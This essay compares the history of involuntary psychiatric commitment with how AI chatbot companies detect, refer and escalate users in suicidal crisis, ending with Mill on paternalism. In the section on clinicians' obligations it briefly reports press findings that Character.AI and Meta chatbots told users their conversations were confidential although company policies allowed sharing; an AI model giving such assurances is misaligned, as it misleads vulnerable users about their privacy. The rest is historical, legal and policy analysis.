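# Coercion and autonomy in AI crisis intervention: lessons from psychiatric history

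## How psychiatry came to use force, and how patients won limits on it

Coercion in mental health care means making a person act or submit against their will, by force or by a threat that leaves no acceptable alternative. Its best-known legal form is civil commitment, or involuntary hospitalisation, in which a person is detained in a psychiatric hospital under civil rather than criminal law. Commitment is both legal and disputed in nearly every country. It takes away the liberty of people who have usually committed no crime, but without it some who are very ill could die from lack of care.

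The companies that run AI chatbots now face a related decision when people in suicidal or psychotic crisis talk to these systems. They must decide when a system may end the conversation, press a user towards help the user does not want, or pass what the user wrote to a relative or the police. A chatbot cannot lock anyone in a ward, but psychiatry has two centuries of experience in overriding people for their own good. Much of what came out of its disasters survives as law on who may override whom, what evidence they need, and what the person must get in return. American courts decided many of the leading cases.

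### Two grounds for detention

*Involuntary Civil Commitment* (Rogers, 2023), written for the United States Congress, describes the two powers of the state that underlie civil commitment in American law. Under *parens patriae* (Latin for "parent of the country"), the state looks after citizens who cannot look after themselves, assuming they cannot make an informed decision about treatment. Under the police power, the state keeps public order and may confine people who threaten their own safety or that of others.

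The choice of ground matters in practice. A state acting as guardian must show that a person needs care and cannot judge that need, and it would then be hard to justify providing none. A state using its police power must predict harm, and that prediction may not depend on whether the person is thinking clearly. Suicide doesn't fit neatly under either ground. Rogers places danger to oneself under the police power, though protecting people from themselves seems closer to a guardian's role. Under the police power, the state must consider everyone within its borders, whereas doctors owe a duty to people other than their patients only in narrow circumstances, made famous by California's Tarasoff case of 1976. American states mostly justified commitment as guardians until the mid-1970s, then relied increasingly on the police power.

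### The asylum and Elizabeth Packard

Before there were asylums, American towns kept mentally ill people in prisons and poorhouses, without treatment. Four privately funded asylums opened in the north-east between 1817 and 1824, and the states then built their own (Testa and West, 2010). Most inmates had conditions that nobody could then cure, such as dementia, seizure disorders and advanced syphilis, so the asylums became permanent homes where care consisted of restraint and sedatives. Admission was easy because it required only evidence of mental illness and a recommendation for treatment, and the law presumed that patients could not decide for themselves.

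Illinois made it even easier for husbands to commit their wives. *Illinois Supreme Court history* (Wheeler, 2021) recounts that an 1823 state law gave anyone accused of insanity a jury trial, but in 1851 the legislature took that right away from married women and let the state hospital at Jacksonville admit them at their husbands' request. In 1860 Theophilus Packard, a Calvinist minister, used the law against his wife Elizabeth. She had spoken out for women's rights and the abolition of slavery, and in a Bible class she had defended religious views that contradicted his preaching.

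Packard describes her commitment in *Marital Power Exemplified in Mrs. Packard's Trial*. Her husband broke in through her bedroom window with an axe, bringing a sheriff and two doctors from his own church. The doctors' only examination was to feel her pulse, and each pronounced her insane without asking her a question. Once she was in the asylum, only her husband could take her out, and he refused to do so until she gave up her opinions. She could not honestly give them up, so the asylum classed her as hopelessly insane. Packard wrote as a campaigner, and her book is not a neutral record, but she was right about the law, which required no evidence of insanity.

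After 42 months the superintendent discharged her as incurable. Her husband then locked her in a room at home and boarded up the windows while he arranged to place her in a Massachusetts asylum for life. A court could intervene now that she was held in a private house rather than the asylum, so her friends obtained a writ of habeas corpus, which orders a jailer to bring the prisoner before a judge and justify the detention. In January 1864 a jury took seven minutes to find her sane.

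Packard spent the rest of her life on law reform. In 1867 Illinois passed a law known as her Personal Liberty Law, which gave everyone accused of insanity a jury trial, and Wheeler credits her with influencing 34 bills in various states. These laws changed the procedure for commitment but not the grounds for it, so a jury could still commit a harmless person who was ill and needed treatment. They also caused delays that few reformers had foreseen. Testa and West describe people waiting in jail for days until a lawyer was free to represent them, and longer for the trial. Psychiatrists protested, and in 1951 the National Institute of Mental Health, a federal agency, published a model law that returned the decision to doctors.

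### Crowded wards, lobotomy and Soviet psychiatry

By then the hospitals were enormous. Testa and West put the American peak at 559,000 inpatients in 1953. Doctors had few treatments to offer them. One was lobotomy, an operation that cuts connections between the frontal lobes and the rest of the brain.

The Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz introduced the first version of lobotomy in 1935. *A historical overview on the rise and downfall of psychosurgery* (Porfyri and Tarantili, 2025) gives his own results for 20 patients: 35% were free of symptoms, 35% were mildly better and 30% were no better. In 1936 the Americans Walter Freeman and James Watts operated on a depressed woman named Alice Hammatt. Six days later she was disoriented and agitated and had difficulty with language, but the operation was still considered a success. Freeman and Watts advised keeping lobotomy for severe cases that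 nothing else had helped, yet it came to be used indiscriminately. *Evolution in the Treatment of Psychiatric Disorders* attributes this partly to the lack of other treatments and partly to the hope of relieving overcrowded asylums. Freeman, emboldened by his early results, later adopted a technique that reached the brain through the eye socket.

More than 10,000 patients in England and Wales had a lobotomy between 1942 and 1954, according to *Family influence and psychiatric care*, a history of hospitals in Devon. A 1961 study classed over 40% of them as recovered or greatly improved, but it appeared too early to measure long-term effects. Those ratings are also suspect because of the harms the operation could cause. *Psychiatric neurosurgery and the Theory of Mind network* lists apathy and abulia, a loss of will or initiative, among them. Patients without initiative were easier to manage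 on a crowded ward, and doctors who took calm for improvement could not tell relief from injury. Such patients also could not easily object. The medical ethics of the time left the decision to the doctor. The practice ended when drugs became available and ethical standards tightened.

The Soviet Union used the same deference to doctors for political ends. *Ending political abuse of psychiatry* (van Voren, 2016) attributes this to both expedience and ideology. A hospital stay has no fixed end, and a government that calls its opponent ill need not answer the opponent's arguments. From 1950 the authorities allowed only Andrei Snezhnevsky's Moscow school of psychiatry. Dissidents were mainly diagnosed with "sluggish schizophrenia", and *Mr Sluggish Schizophrenia* (van Voren, 2021) puts the number forced into hospital in the thousands. In van Voren's account, legal procedure and good intentions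 did not prevent the abuse. Officials often followed the same legal steps as in an ordinary prosecution, and most Soviet psychiatrists, cut off from colleagues abroad, sincerely believed that people who opposed the regime were ill.

Psychiatrists outside the Soviet Union were slow to respond to the political abuse of psychiatry there. *Politicization of psychiatry and the improvement of ethical standards in the 1970s* dates serious discussion to 1971, when the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky smuggled out copies of forensic reports, but the World Congress of Psychiatry put off a statement until it had fuller documents. In 1977 the World Psychiatric Association adopted the Hawaii Declaration, which told psychiatrists not to take part in compulsory treatment of people who had no psychiatric illness. A doctor could satisfy that rule by using a broad enough diagnosis, and exclusion was more effective.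 The Soviet society withdrew from the association under pressure in 1983 and returned on conditions six years later, and van Voren thinks the loss of face helped to end the abuse.

### The critics and the survivors' movement

In the West, two books published in 1961 attacked the assumption that psychiatric hospitals were good for their patients. The sociologist Erving Goffman had spent a year observing daily life at Saint Elizabeths, the federal mental hospital in Washington. His *Asylums* describes it as a "total institution", a place like a prison or a barracks where people eat, sleep and work under a single authority, and argues that much of what staff took for symptoms was an ordinary reaction to living there. The psychiatrist Thomas Szasz went further in *The Myth of Mental Illness*, arguing that "mental illness" is a metaphor for problems in living. He opposed all involuntary hospitalisation.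 Most psychiatrists rejected his argument, which offered little help for people too confused to eat.

Former patients began to organise around 1970, in groups such as the Mental Patients' Liberation Front in Boston. Some called themselves psychiatric survivors because they saw themselves as having survived their treatment. Judi Chamberlin, who had entered hospital with depression after a miscarriage in 1966 and was later committed, wrote the movement's best-known book, *On Our Own* (1978). She wanted more than fair hearings, and the book argues for crisis houses and drop-in centres that are run by former patients and that people can leave when they like. It treats force as incompatible with help, however kind the staff are.

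*The Supreme Court Examines Civil Commitment Issues*, a law-review retrospective, credits the psychiatrists who wanted to abolish commitment with making lawyers ask whether the state should have the power to commit people at all and, if so, why patients should get fewer safeguards than criminal defendants. Senate hearings in the early 1970s on Soviet abuses of psychiatry added to concern about American practice.

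### What the American reforms changed

In 1964 Congress passed a commitment law for the District of Columbia, known as the Ervin Act. Mental illness alone was no longer enough to commit someone, and the person also had to be likely to injure themselves or others. States used the law as a model.

The Act's first famous beneficiary was Catherine Lake, whom a policeman found wandering in Washington in 1962, when she was sixty. Doctors diagnosed a brain disease of ageing. A psychiatrist testified that she would not hurt anyone or intentionally harm herself, but she got lost, once for about 32 hours. The trial court found her a danger to herself because she wandered and could not manage alone, and committed her to Saint Elizabeths. The appeal was about how much liberty that kind of danger justified taking. Testa and West describe her as showing no danger to herself or others, contrary to the trial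 court's finding.

In *Lake v. Cameron*, Bazelon (1966) wrote for a five-to-four majority that detention for a person's own protection "should not go beyond what is necessary". He sent the case back with a list of options to explore, including day care, a foster home, public health nursing and an identity card that would let the police take the patient, Lake, home. He made the government responsible for the search because a poor patient had no means of finding out what existed. The decision gave rise to the least restrictive alternative, the rule that the state may take no more liberty than its purpose requires. It required a search for milder options before a court chose the hospital, but did not change the standard of proof. Warren Burger, later Chief Justice of the United States, dissented. He wrote that Lake had asked for her release, not for a survey of social services that no court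 was equipped to run.

Walsh (1967), in *Lake v. Cameron*, reported the survey's result. The hospital's foster homes were unsuitable for someone who wandered. The city's home for the elderly could not stop people from leaving. Public funds would not cover a private nursing home with constant supervision. "While this inquiry has shown the need, it has not shown the availability," the judge wrote. Lake stayed in the hospital, though American psychiatrists still have to apply the principle she won.

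California's Lanterman-Petris-Short Act, passed in 1967 and in force from 1969, changed both the grounds for commitment and the procedure. It replaced indefinite commitment with short stages: up to 72 hours for evaluation, then up to 14 days of treatment, then longer only if further grounds were shown. At each stage the person had to be a danger to self or others, or "gravely disabled", meaning unable to provide for food, clothing or shelter. For grave disability, a court could appoint a conservator, a kind of guardian, for a year at a time. The time limits meant that a patient went home if nobody acted to extend the stay, whereas under the old laws the patient would have remained.

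Hospitals also had a poor record of caring for the people they detained. In the D.C. Circuit's *Tribby v. Cameron* (1967), the government conceded that a man it was holding received little or no treatment. He had seen a psychiatrist about three times in four months, and his only programme was what the hospital called "environmental therapy". The same court had found a right to treatment in the Ervin Act a year earlier. In *Wyatt v. Stickney* (1971), Frank Johnson, a federal judge in Alabama, found one in the Constitution. The case concerned Bryce Hospital, which held about 5,000 patients and had just laid off staff. Johnson reasoned that a state which confines people in order to treat them must treat them, and in 1972 he ordered minimum standards for staffing and living conditions and an individual plan for every patient. *Wyatt* did not limit whom Alabama could detain, but it gave the state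 a reason to detain fewer people, because decent care cost more than discharge.

*Lessard v. Schmidt* (1972) went furthest in limiting involuntary commitment. Three federal judges struck down Wisconsin's commitment procedures and required new protections, most of them borrowed from criminal law: detailed notice, a preliminary hearing within 48 hours, a lawyer, a right to silence in the psychiatric interview, and proof beyond a reasonable doubt. They also allowed commitment only when a recent act showed an extreme likelihood of immediate harm. The ruling bound only Wisconsin, and the Supreme Court later vacated it on other grounds, but legislatures in other states drew on it.

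In *O'Connor v. Donaldson* (1975), the Supreme Court set a national minimum for the grounds on which a state could confine a psychiatric patient. Kenneth Donaldson had spent nearly 15 years in a Florida hospital with a diagnosis of paranoid schizophrenia. The evidence showed that he had never endangered others, was not suicidal and had held a job before his confinement. The hospital held him without treating him, on a ward with one doctor, an obstetrician, for about 1,000 patients. The justices ruled that a state may not simply keep in custody someone who is "dangerous to no one and can live safely in freedom". They did not settle how dangerous a person has to be before a state can confine them, and they declined to decide whether a detained patient has a right to treatment. Chief Justice Burger wrote separately to reject the idea that confinement creates such a right.

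In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the Supreme Court required "clear and convincing evidence" for involuntary commitment, a standard between the usual civil one (more likely true than not) and the criminal one (beyond a reasonable doubt). The Court reasoned that the lower standard would put too many people in hospital by mistake, and that the higher one, which *Lessard* had required, was too much to expect of psychiatrists, who have to predict behaviour. The practical effect was modest, since by Rogers's account Texas was the only state where a court had approved the lower standard. The justices also thought a mistaken commitment less final than a mistaken conviction, because continuing medical review and the concern of family and friends would correct it. That confidence now looks misplaced. In *Clark v. Cohen* (1986), which Rogers also recounts, a woman had protested against her detention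 for more than 28 years without ever getting a hearing.

*Vitek v. Jones* (1980) gave prisoners facing transfer to a mental hospital the right to written notice and a hearing at which they could call and question witnesses. *Foucha v. Louisiana* (1992) held that dangerousness without mental illness does not justify confinement in a mental hospital either.

The power to commit patients had long included the power to medicate them, and two groups of cases from the late 1970s separated the two. In *Rennie v. Klein*, a New Jersey case, federal judges eventually recognised a right to refuse antipsychotic drugs but let hospital doctors override it if they exercised professional judgment. The Massachusetts case, named after the patient Rubie Rogers, grew out of patients' rights meetings that the Mental Patients' Liberation Front held at Boston State Hospital. In 1983 the state's highest court held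 that, outside emergencies, a committed patient may refuse medication until a judge finds the patient incompetent, and that the judge must then decide as the patient would have. *Wyatt* had required hospitals to provide treatment, and these cases added a right to refuse it. The psychiatrists Paul Appelbaum and Thomas Gutheil complained in 1979 that patients would be "rotting with their rights on" if hospitals could hold them but not treat them.

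### Hospitals closed and care missing

Their phrase adapted one by Darold Treffert, a psychiatrist who ran a state hospital in Wisconsin. He wrote in 1973 that patients there were "dying with their rights on". He described people who had died after officials or courts judged that they did not meet the new standard for detention.

Under a need-for-treatment rule, a family could get help for a relative who was getting worse and refusing care. Testa and West describe the objection that, under a dangerousness rule, nobody steps in against a person's wishes until they become suicidal, violent or grossly unable to look after themselves. They cite interviews with mothers who had watched a son or daughter deteriorate in stages before anyone would act. Severe mental illness often takes away the insight that leads people to ask for help, so those who wait longest may be the least able to see that they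 need it.

Meanwhile the hospitals were emptying, in what became known as deinstitutionalisation. Antipsychotic drugs, beginning with chlorpromazine in the early 1950s, made it plausible for patients whom doctors had thought lifelong cases to live outside hospital. In 1963 President Kennedy signed an Act to fund community mental health centres. Medicaid, the public insurance for poor people introduced in 1965, did not pay for most patients under 65 in mental hospitals, which gave states a financial reason to move them out. Testa and West report that the number of inpatients fell from more than 550,000 in 1950 to 30,000 by the 1990s. The community centres never came close to replacing the lost hospital care. Only about half of those planned opened, and many served people with milder problems.

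Many former patients, and many younger people who would once have become patients, ended up on the street or in jail. Testa and West cite a federal estimate that up to 25% of homeless Americans had a mental illness, compared with about 6% of the general population. The Treatment Advocacy Center, which campaigns for wider use of involuntary commitment, estimated in 2014 that jails and prisons held roughly ten times as many people with serious mental illness as state hospitals did.

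It is hard to establish how much of this the commitment reforms caused. The hospital population peaked in 1953 and had fallen by more than a third by 1970, before *Lessard*, *O'Connor*, and most states' revisions of their statutes. Housing costs and drug use also drive homelessness. Treffert described cases but gave no rates, so we can't tell how many people a looser commitment law would have saved or how many it would have locked up needlessly. Packard's campaign also began from a single case. The charge about money is easier to prove. Courts gave patients the right to leave hospital or stay out of it, and states saved money on beds but spent too little on alternatives. The 1967 ruling on Catherine Lake had already shown this lack of alternatives for one patient. A welfare official testified that people with similar diagnoses were living in nursing and foster homes at public expense, but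 the judge found nowhere in the city except the hospital that could give Lake the constant supervision she needed.

States responded to the complaint about waiting too long mostly by broadening the definition of danger. Most now count an inability to meet basic needs for food, shelter and clothing as danger to oneself. North Carolina's law also covers people who cannot manage their daily responsibilities and social relations, if there is a reasonable probability that they will suffer serious physical debilitation in the near future without treatment. In effect, these laws restore the guardian's ground for commitment but classify it as dangerousness.

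Italy's Law 180 of 1978, associated with the psychiatrist Franco Basaglia, barred new admissions to mental hospitals and moved compulsory treatment to small wards in general hospitals. Two doctors must propose the treatment, the mayor must order it, and a judge must confirm the order within 48 hours. Each order lasts seven days and is renewable. The legal ground is need rather than dangerousness. The person must need urgent treatment and be refusing it, and there must be no way to give it outside hospital. The law's results depended on what services each region built. Trieste, where Basaglia had worked, set up community centres that stay open round the clock. Elsewhere, families provided much of the care for years, and the last of the old hospitals closed only in the late 1990s.

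### The law now

Current law is divided on involuntary commitment. The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, provides that a disability can never justify taking away someone's liberty, and that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. The committee that monitors the treaty reads this as a ban on all involuntary commitment on grounds of mental illness, even where the law also requires a finding of danger. Many governments that ratified the treaty do not accept that reading, and the United States has signed but not ratified it. In October 2023 the World Health Organization and the UN human rights office published *Mental health, human rights and legislation*, guidance that adopts the committee's reading and urges states to remove coercion from their mental health laws. The guidance is not binding, but if governments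 followed it, they would abolish the legal ground for psychiatric detention, which no earlier reform had attempted.

*Factors and Processes Facilitating Recovery from Coercion in Mental Health Services* (Berring, Georgaca and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of ten European countries in which the use of coercive measures ranged from 21% to 59%. Across Pacific Rim countries, the use of mechanical restraint varied 3,000-fold. Differences this large suggest that the use of coercion depends a good deal on local habit, as well as on how ill the patients are.

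England and Wales have kept involuntary commitment but tightened the rules for it. The Mental Health Act 1983 allowed detention for a person's own health or safety or to protect others, so English law never limited detention to dangerous people, as American law did. A government-commissioned review reported in 2018, when detentions were rising and services detained Black people at about four times the rate of white people. The resulting Mental Health Act 2025 requires a risk of serious harm and makes clinicians consider how likely the harm is and how soon it would occur. Longer detention will also require a reasonable prospect that treatment will benefit the patient, and autism or a learning disability alone will no longer justify it. Patients will be able to choose who represents their interests, instead of having a relative assigned by law. Much of this has not yet taken effect, and Dalley,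 Woods and Crackett, in *Preparing for the Mental Health Act 2025*, expect the changes to take about ten years to phase in. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Major expansion of community mental health support across England* (2026) promises £343 million for 159 local mental health centres.

American policy has been moving the other way. In November 2022 New York City announced that police officers and other officials could send homeless people to hospital involuntarily if they suspected they were a danger to themselves. Civil liberties groups objected that the policy would frighten people away from care. In 2023 California widened its definition of "gravely disabled" to include severe addiction and an inability to attend to personal safety or necessary medical care. In a July 2025 executive order, *Ending Crime and Disorder on America's Streets*, President Trump directed the Attorney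 General to seek the reversal of court precedents that impede commitment, and offered states help in adopting more flexible standards. The order covers mentally ill people who pose a risk to themselves or the public, and those who live on the streets and cannot care for themselves. Commitment remains a matter of state law, and a president cannot overrule *O'Connor* or *Addington*, so his administration has to rely on lawsuits and federal grants to carry out the order.

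## What a chatbot does when a user is in crisis

Commitment law governs what courts, doctors and police officers may do with a person who is already in front of them. A company that runs a chatbot decides what to do much earlier, while the person is still typing, and for far more people.

The best-known estimate of how many users are in crisis comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It estimated that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, with some overlap between the groups. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) still relied on the same data in September 2026, when it calculated that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. With the same number of users,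 around half a million would show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The number who mention suicide at all is presumably higher than the estimate, because OpenAI counted only explicit signs of planning or intent. The percentages are not diagnoses, and OpenAI warned that they could change materially as its methods improved.

Much of this use comes from people with little other help. In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) cite a finding that up to one in eight American adolescents turn to chatbots for mental health support. They also cite estimates that more than half of people with mental health conditions never seek treatment. They wrote the primer for Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include AI companies, before a March 2026 workshop with companies, clinicians and people who had been suicidal. It describes company practices in February 2026, and several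 companies have changed theirs since.

### The response, step by step

The system first has to detect a sign of crisis. The chatbot's own model may pick it up from the conversation, and some companies also run a classifier, a small AI model that sorts text into categories. Anthropic explained in December 2025 that its classifier scans active conversations with its chatbot, Claude, and flags fiction centred on suicide as well as statements about the user's own life. ChatGPT can also carry a warning sign from one conversation into the next. Clinicians advised OpenAI on when the system should write a "safety summary" of a conversation and how long ChatGPT should take it into account in later ones. The company chooses what counts as a sign. The user doesn't see the detection happen, and no one asks for their permission at that moment. Saltz and Leibowicz found that chatbots generally had no consent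 mechanism for sensitive health information.

Companies decide in advance what a good reply to a user in crisis looks like and train the model towards it, often with advice from clinicians. Psychiatrists and psychologists who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. The system may also switch to a different model. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), OpenAI had begun to route conversations with signs of acute distress to a "reasoning" model, whichever model the user had picked. The company said this model applied safety guidelines more consistently.

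In early 2026, companies' stated policies on how a chatbot should reply to a user in crisis differed. OpenAI emphasised empathy and "grounding", simple exercises that turn a person's attention back to their surroundings. Google's policy for its chatbot Gemini, as Saltz and Leibowicz summarise it, was to show crisis resources and not continue the conversation. Yet when they sent Gemini a message about self-harm that February, it answered with a long list of coping exercises, so a published policy is only a rough guide to what a user will see. Replies also get less reliable as conversations get longer. In Anthropic's tests of late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages with a clear risk, but in only 86% of longer scenarios, which varied in severity. OpenAI also trains ChatGPT to refuse to give instructions for suicide or self-harm. According to OpenAI's *Introducing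 Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), the system redirects such requests and shows local crisis services instead.

A referral, a recommendation to contact a person or service outside the conversation, can appear in the chatbot's reply or in a banner added by other software. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, a detection system separate from Claude displays the banner. The user can dismiss it for about two hours, and the user's choice does not affect the account. Anthropic sends the helpline nothing about the conversation. By contrast, *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) describes a panel in Google's Gemini that lets the user call, text or chat with a hotline at one touch, an option that stays visible for the rest of the conversation. Smaller companies follow a similar pattern. Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol*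 (2025), which covers the chatbot Pi, provides for acknowledging the user's distress, encouraging them to seek support and referring them to a local service through ThroughLine, the helpline directory that Anthropic also uses.

Chatbots do not always refer users in crisis to help, and when they do, a phone number may not be enough. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported research which found that chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to direct users to help. Saltz and Leibowicz distinguish a phone number from a safety plan, the written list of warning signs, coping strategies and contacts that a clinician and patient draw up together. Anthropic now links to a free tool from the non-profit Koko that lets users write such a plan in about five minutes, but without a clinician.

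All the steps so far can happen without a person reading the conversation. ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature, which lets adults name someone OpenAI may notify, requires staff review before any alert. If the automated system detects a serious concern, ChatGPT first shows the user a notice that OpenAI may notify the contact. A small trained team then reviews the situation and decides whether to do so. OpenAI aims to complete this review within an hour. Users agree to the process in advance and can withdraw at any time.

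Teenagers have less control under the system described in Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026). The system alerts parents who use Instagram's supervision tools when their teenager shows signs of distress in conversations with Meta AI, the company's chatbot. Staff read every flagged chat before an alert goes out, and they send the alert even if the teenager's intent is ambiguous. The teenager has no say over a particular alert, and Meta's announcement includes no promise of a warning beforehand. Anthropic's protocol on suicide and self-harm describes no human review of the conversations its classifier flags, though it has staff procedures for concerns that reach the company in other ways, such as reports from users.

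Escalation means passing information about a user to someone outside the conversation, and its most serious form is reporting the user to the police. In February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that reported people at risk of suicide to the police. OpenAI had said in August 2025 that it did not do so, out of respect for users' privacy. In July 2026, Meta announced that it was building a way to contact emergency services when an adult's or teenager's conversation with Meta AI suggests an imminent risk of suicide. Meta already does this for posts on Facebook and Instagram, and it made more than 19,000 such referrals worldwide in 2025. In the announcement, Meta did not promise to ask users before contacting emergency services.

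The company may also restrict the user's account. The best-documented case concerned danger to other people. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the account of the person who later carried out the attack at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia. Staff reviewed the account and closed it, but did not tell the police because they saw no credible and imminent plan. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, described these events in a letter to the Canadian government, and added that the company had since loosened its referral criteria and would now report the account to the police. The attacker had also used a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after the attacker's name became public.

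A user in crisis can also lose their account for being under 18. Claude is for adults only, and Anthropic disables accounts once a review confirms that they belong to minors. A seventeen-year-old who mentions their age while describing suicidal thoughts could therefore lose access.

For adults, the published crisis responses for Claude and Gemini go no further than referring the user to help. ChatGPT's can include alerting one person the user has chosen, and Meta intends to go as far as alerting the emergency services. Other companies have published less. In early 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok reportedly gave crisis resources inconsistently, and Saltz and Leibowicz found no mention of suicide or self-harm in the terms of use of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.

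### A ladder of pressures

Paul Appelbaum, one of the two psychiatrists behind the phrase "rotting with their rights on", later worked with the London psychiatrist George Szmukler to rank the pressures clinicians put on patients who are reluctant to accept treatment. Their 2008 paper in the *Journal of Mental Health* describes five levels, from mildest to strongest. The examples below illustrate each level, and three of the chatbot examples are hypothetical.

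| Level | In psychiatry | With a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion: giving reasons and leaving the choice to the person | A doctor explains why she recommends a drug | A reply explains how a helpline might help, and a banner gives the number |
| Interpersonal leverage: using the person's attachment or wish to please | A patient takes his tablets so as not to disappoint a nurse he likes | A companion chatbot pleads with a devoted user to call a helpline (hypothetical) |
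| Inducement: offering something extra for agreeing | A clinic gives shopping vouchers to patients who attend | A company gives a free month to users who complete a safety plan (hypothetical) |
| Threat: making the person worse off for declining | A doctor warns a patient to come in voluntarily or face commitment | A message warns that the account will close unless the user calls a helpline (hypothetical) |
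| Compulsion: using legal force | Police take a patient to hospital under a court order | A company alerts the police, who may take the user to hospital |

In a crisis, chatbots mostly try to persuade the user. Google's panel is more persistent than Anthropic's banner, but users can ignore either one and continue.

The line between inducement and threat is harder to apply. For Szmukler and Appelbaum, a proposal is a threat if refusing it means losing something the person was already entitled to, and an inducement if it does not. Suppose a chatbot will keep talking only if the user first calls a helpline. If the user has no claim to the conversation, this is an inducement. If the company does owe something to a person who has confided in its product and told nobody else, it is a threat. Saltz and Leibowicz lean towards the second view, since they think that cutting off a conversation can amount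 to abandoning the user and may itself be a harm. A detained patient's entitlements come from statutes and from cases such as *Wyatt*, but what a chatbot company owes its users is far less settled.

ChatGPT's notice about alerting a trusted contact resembles a threat but sets no condition, because the user cannot avert the alert by accepting treatment. The user also chose the contact, but may still feel threatened if they dread that person finding out. Once an alert goes out, the pressure comes from the friend or parent who receives it. Meta demands nothing of the teenager, but a worried parent can plead, bargain or take the phone away, which are three different levels of the ladder.

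Some of the steps don't fit on the ladder, because it ranks ways of getting people to accept treatment. Detection and human review don't require the user to accept anything. Closing an account without warning is a sanction, and it becomes a threat only when the company warns users that it will close their accounts if they decline help. Refusing to give instructions for suicide is closer to what clinicians call means restriction, which makes it harder for a person to get hold of something dangerous. Detection differs most from usual psychiatric practice, because a patient in an interview normally knows that a doctor is assessing them. A ChatGPT user may learn of the assessment only from a notice, and a user whom the system misjudges as safe never learns of it.

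### How far the comparison with psychiatry goes

Unlike Kenneth Donaldson, who could not leave his hospital, a chatbot user can close the window. As long as the response stays on the screen, no one is detained, so time limits on detention and hearings before a judge do not apply. However, closing the window does not withdraw information that the company has already passed on. Some users would also find it hard to leave. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* lists users who prefer talking to AI and do not want a referral to human services as one of the industry's unsolved problems.

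Chatbots also lack a clinician's obligations. A therapist explains at the start when they would have to break confidentiality, for instance over suicidal intent, and can face professional and legal penalties for breaking it wrongly. *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* (2026), an editorial in a journal of psychiatry and law, contrasts this with press findings that chatbots from Character.AI and Meta told users their conversations were confidential. The companies' privacy policies allowed them to share what users wrote with third parties. Without a clinician's obligations, a company is freer to do nothing, but it also isn't bound by the professional rules that would restrain a clinician from intervening too much. Legislators have begun to fill the gap, for example with California's law on companion chatbots.

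Companies have more power than any hospital in one respect, because they can change a threshold for millions of users overnight. A ward that restrains people too readily harms only its own patients. If OpenAI sent the police to only 1% of a million people each week, that would mean 10,000 visits a week, and within two weeks the total would pass the number of referrals Meta made in all of 2025. Even a small error rate would then affect many people who were in no danger.

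Those people would also find the decision hard to question. Elizabeth Packard's friends could take her case to a judge, and Catherine Lake could appeal. A user can dismiss a banner, but has no easy way to learn which sentence triggered the classifier or how a reviewer read it. If police arrive because the system classified a short story as a plan, the officers did not make that judgment and may not know how the company reached it.

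When a company contacts the police about a user in crisis, any force comes from the police and the hospital. The company therefore resembles a relative who asks to have someone committed more than a psychiatrist. Theophilus Packard needed a sheriff and an asylum superintendent to confine his wife, but they would not have acted without his request. The company usually has better motives than he did, but it also knows that others may use force as a result.

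Someone Saltz and Leibowicz consulted proposed a milder model, the "gatekeeper". Suicide-prevention programmes train members of the public as gatekeepers, who ask people directly about suicide, persuade them to accept help and refer them to it. The role fits a chatbot that only refers users to help, but it fits less well if the company can also call the police, because users may then have a reason to hide that they are in danger. Some people who have been suicidal already avoid helplines because they fear an involuntary psychiatric hold.

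## When overriding a person's wishes can be justified

Suppose an adult tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts and asks it to tell nobody. If the company alerts a relative or the police anyway for the user's own good, philosophers call this paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* suggests that an act is paternalistic if it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, and only because whoever does it believes it will benefit that person. An alert can fit this description even if nobody uses force, because the user loses control over who knows. If the company sends the alert mainly to avoid a lawsuit, it is not acting paternalistically, so arguments for paternalism cannot justify the alert.

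### Mill and the unsafe bridge

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may use power over an adult against his will only to prevent harm to others. The adult's own good "is not a sufficient warrant". It gives other people a reason to argue or plead with him, but not to compel him or make him suffer for declining. Mill based this on utility, not on abstract rights. He thought people gain more by letting each other live as they see fit than by forcing each other to live well.

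John Stuart Mill's best-known example concerns a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, *On Liberty* allows anyone to seize him and turn him back, since "he does not desire to fall into the river". If a fall is possible but not certain, others may warn him but must let him cross, because only he can judge whether the crossing is worth the risk. Mill made exceptions for a child, someone delirious, and anyone too excited or absorbed to reflect properly.

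The example does not fit suicide neatly. A person who wants to die is not mistaken about the outcome, so the ignorance that justified seizing the man is missing. Mill's exception for excitement and absorption might cover most people in a suicidal crisis or very few, depending on how much reflection he required. A chatbot also usually has time to give a warning, and the company can hardly claim otherwise while the user is still typing.

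Mill's readers disagree about what he would have allowed people to do to themselves. He held that nobody may sell himself into slavery, because doing so gives up all later freedom, and suicide does the same. But the American philosopher Joel Feinberg (1971), in *Legal Paternalism*, preferred to read Mill as giving each person sovereignty over himself, like a country's over its territory. On that reading, even suicide is permissible if the person truly chooses it and it does not directly affect other people's interests. The word "directly" matters because a suicide can devastate a family. Feinberg admitted that he was assuming one can distinguish conduct that mainly concerns oneself from conduct that concerns others. Without that distinction, any paternalistic law could be presented as protecting other people.

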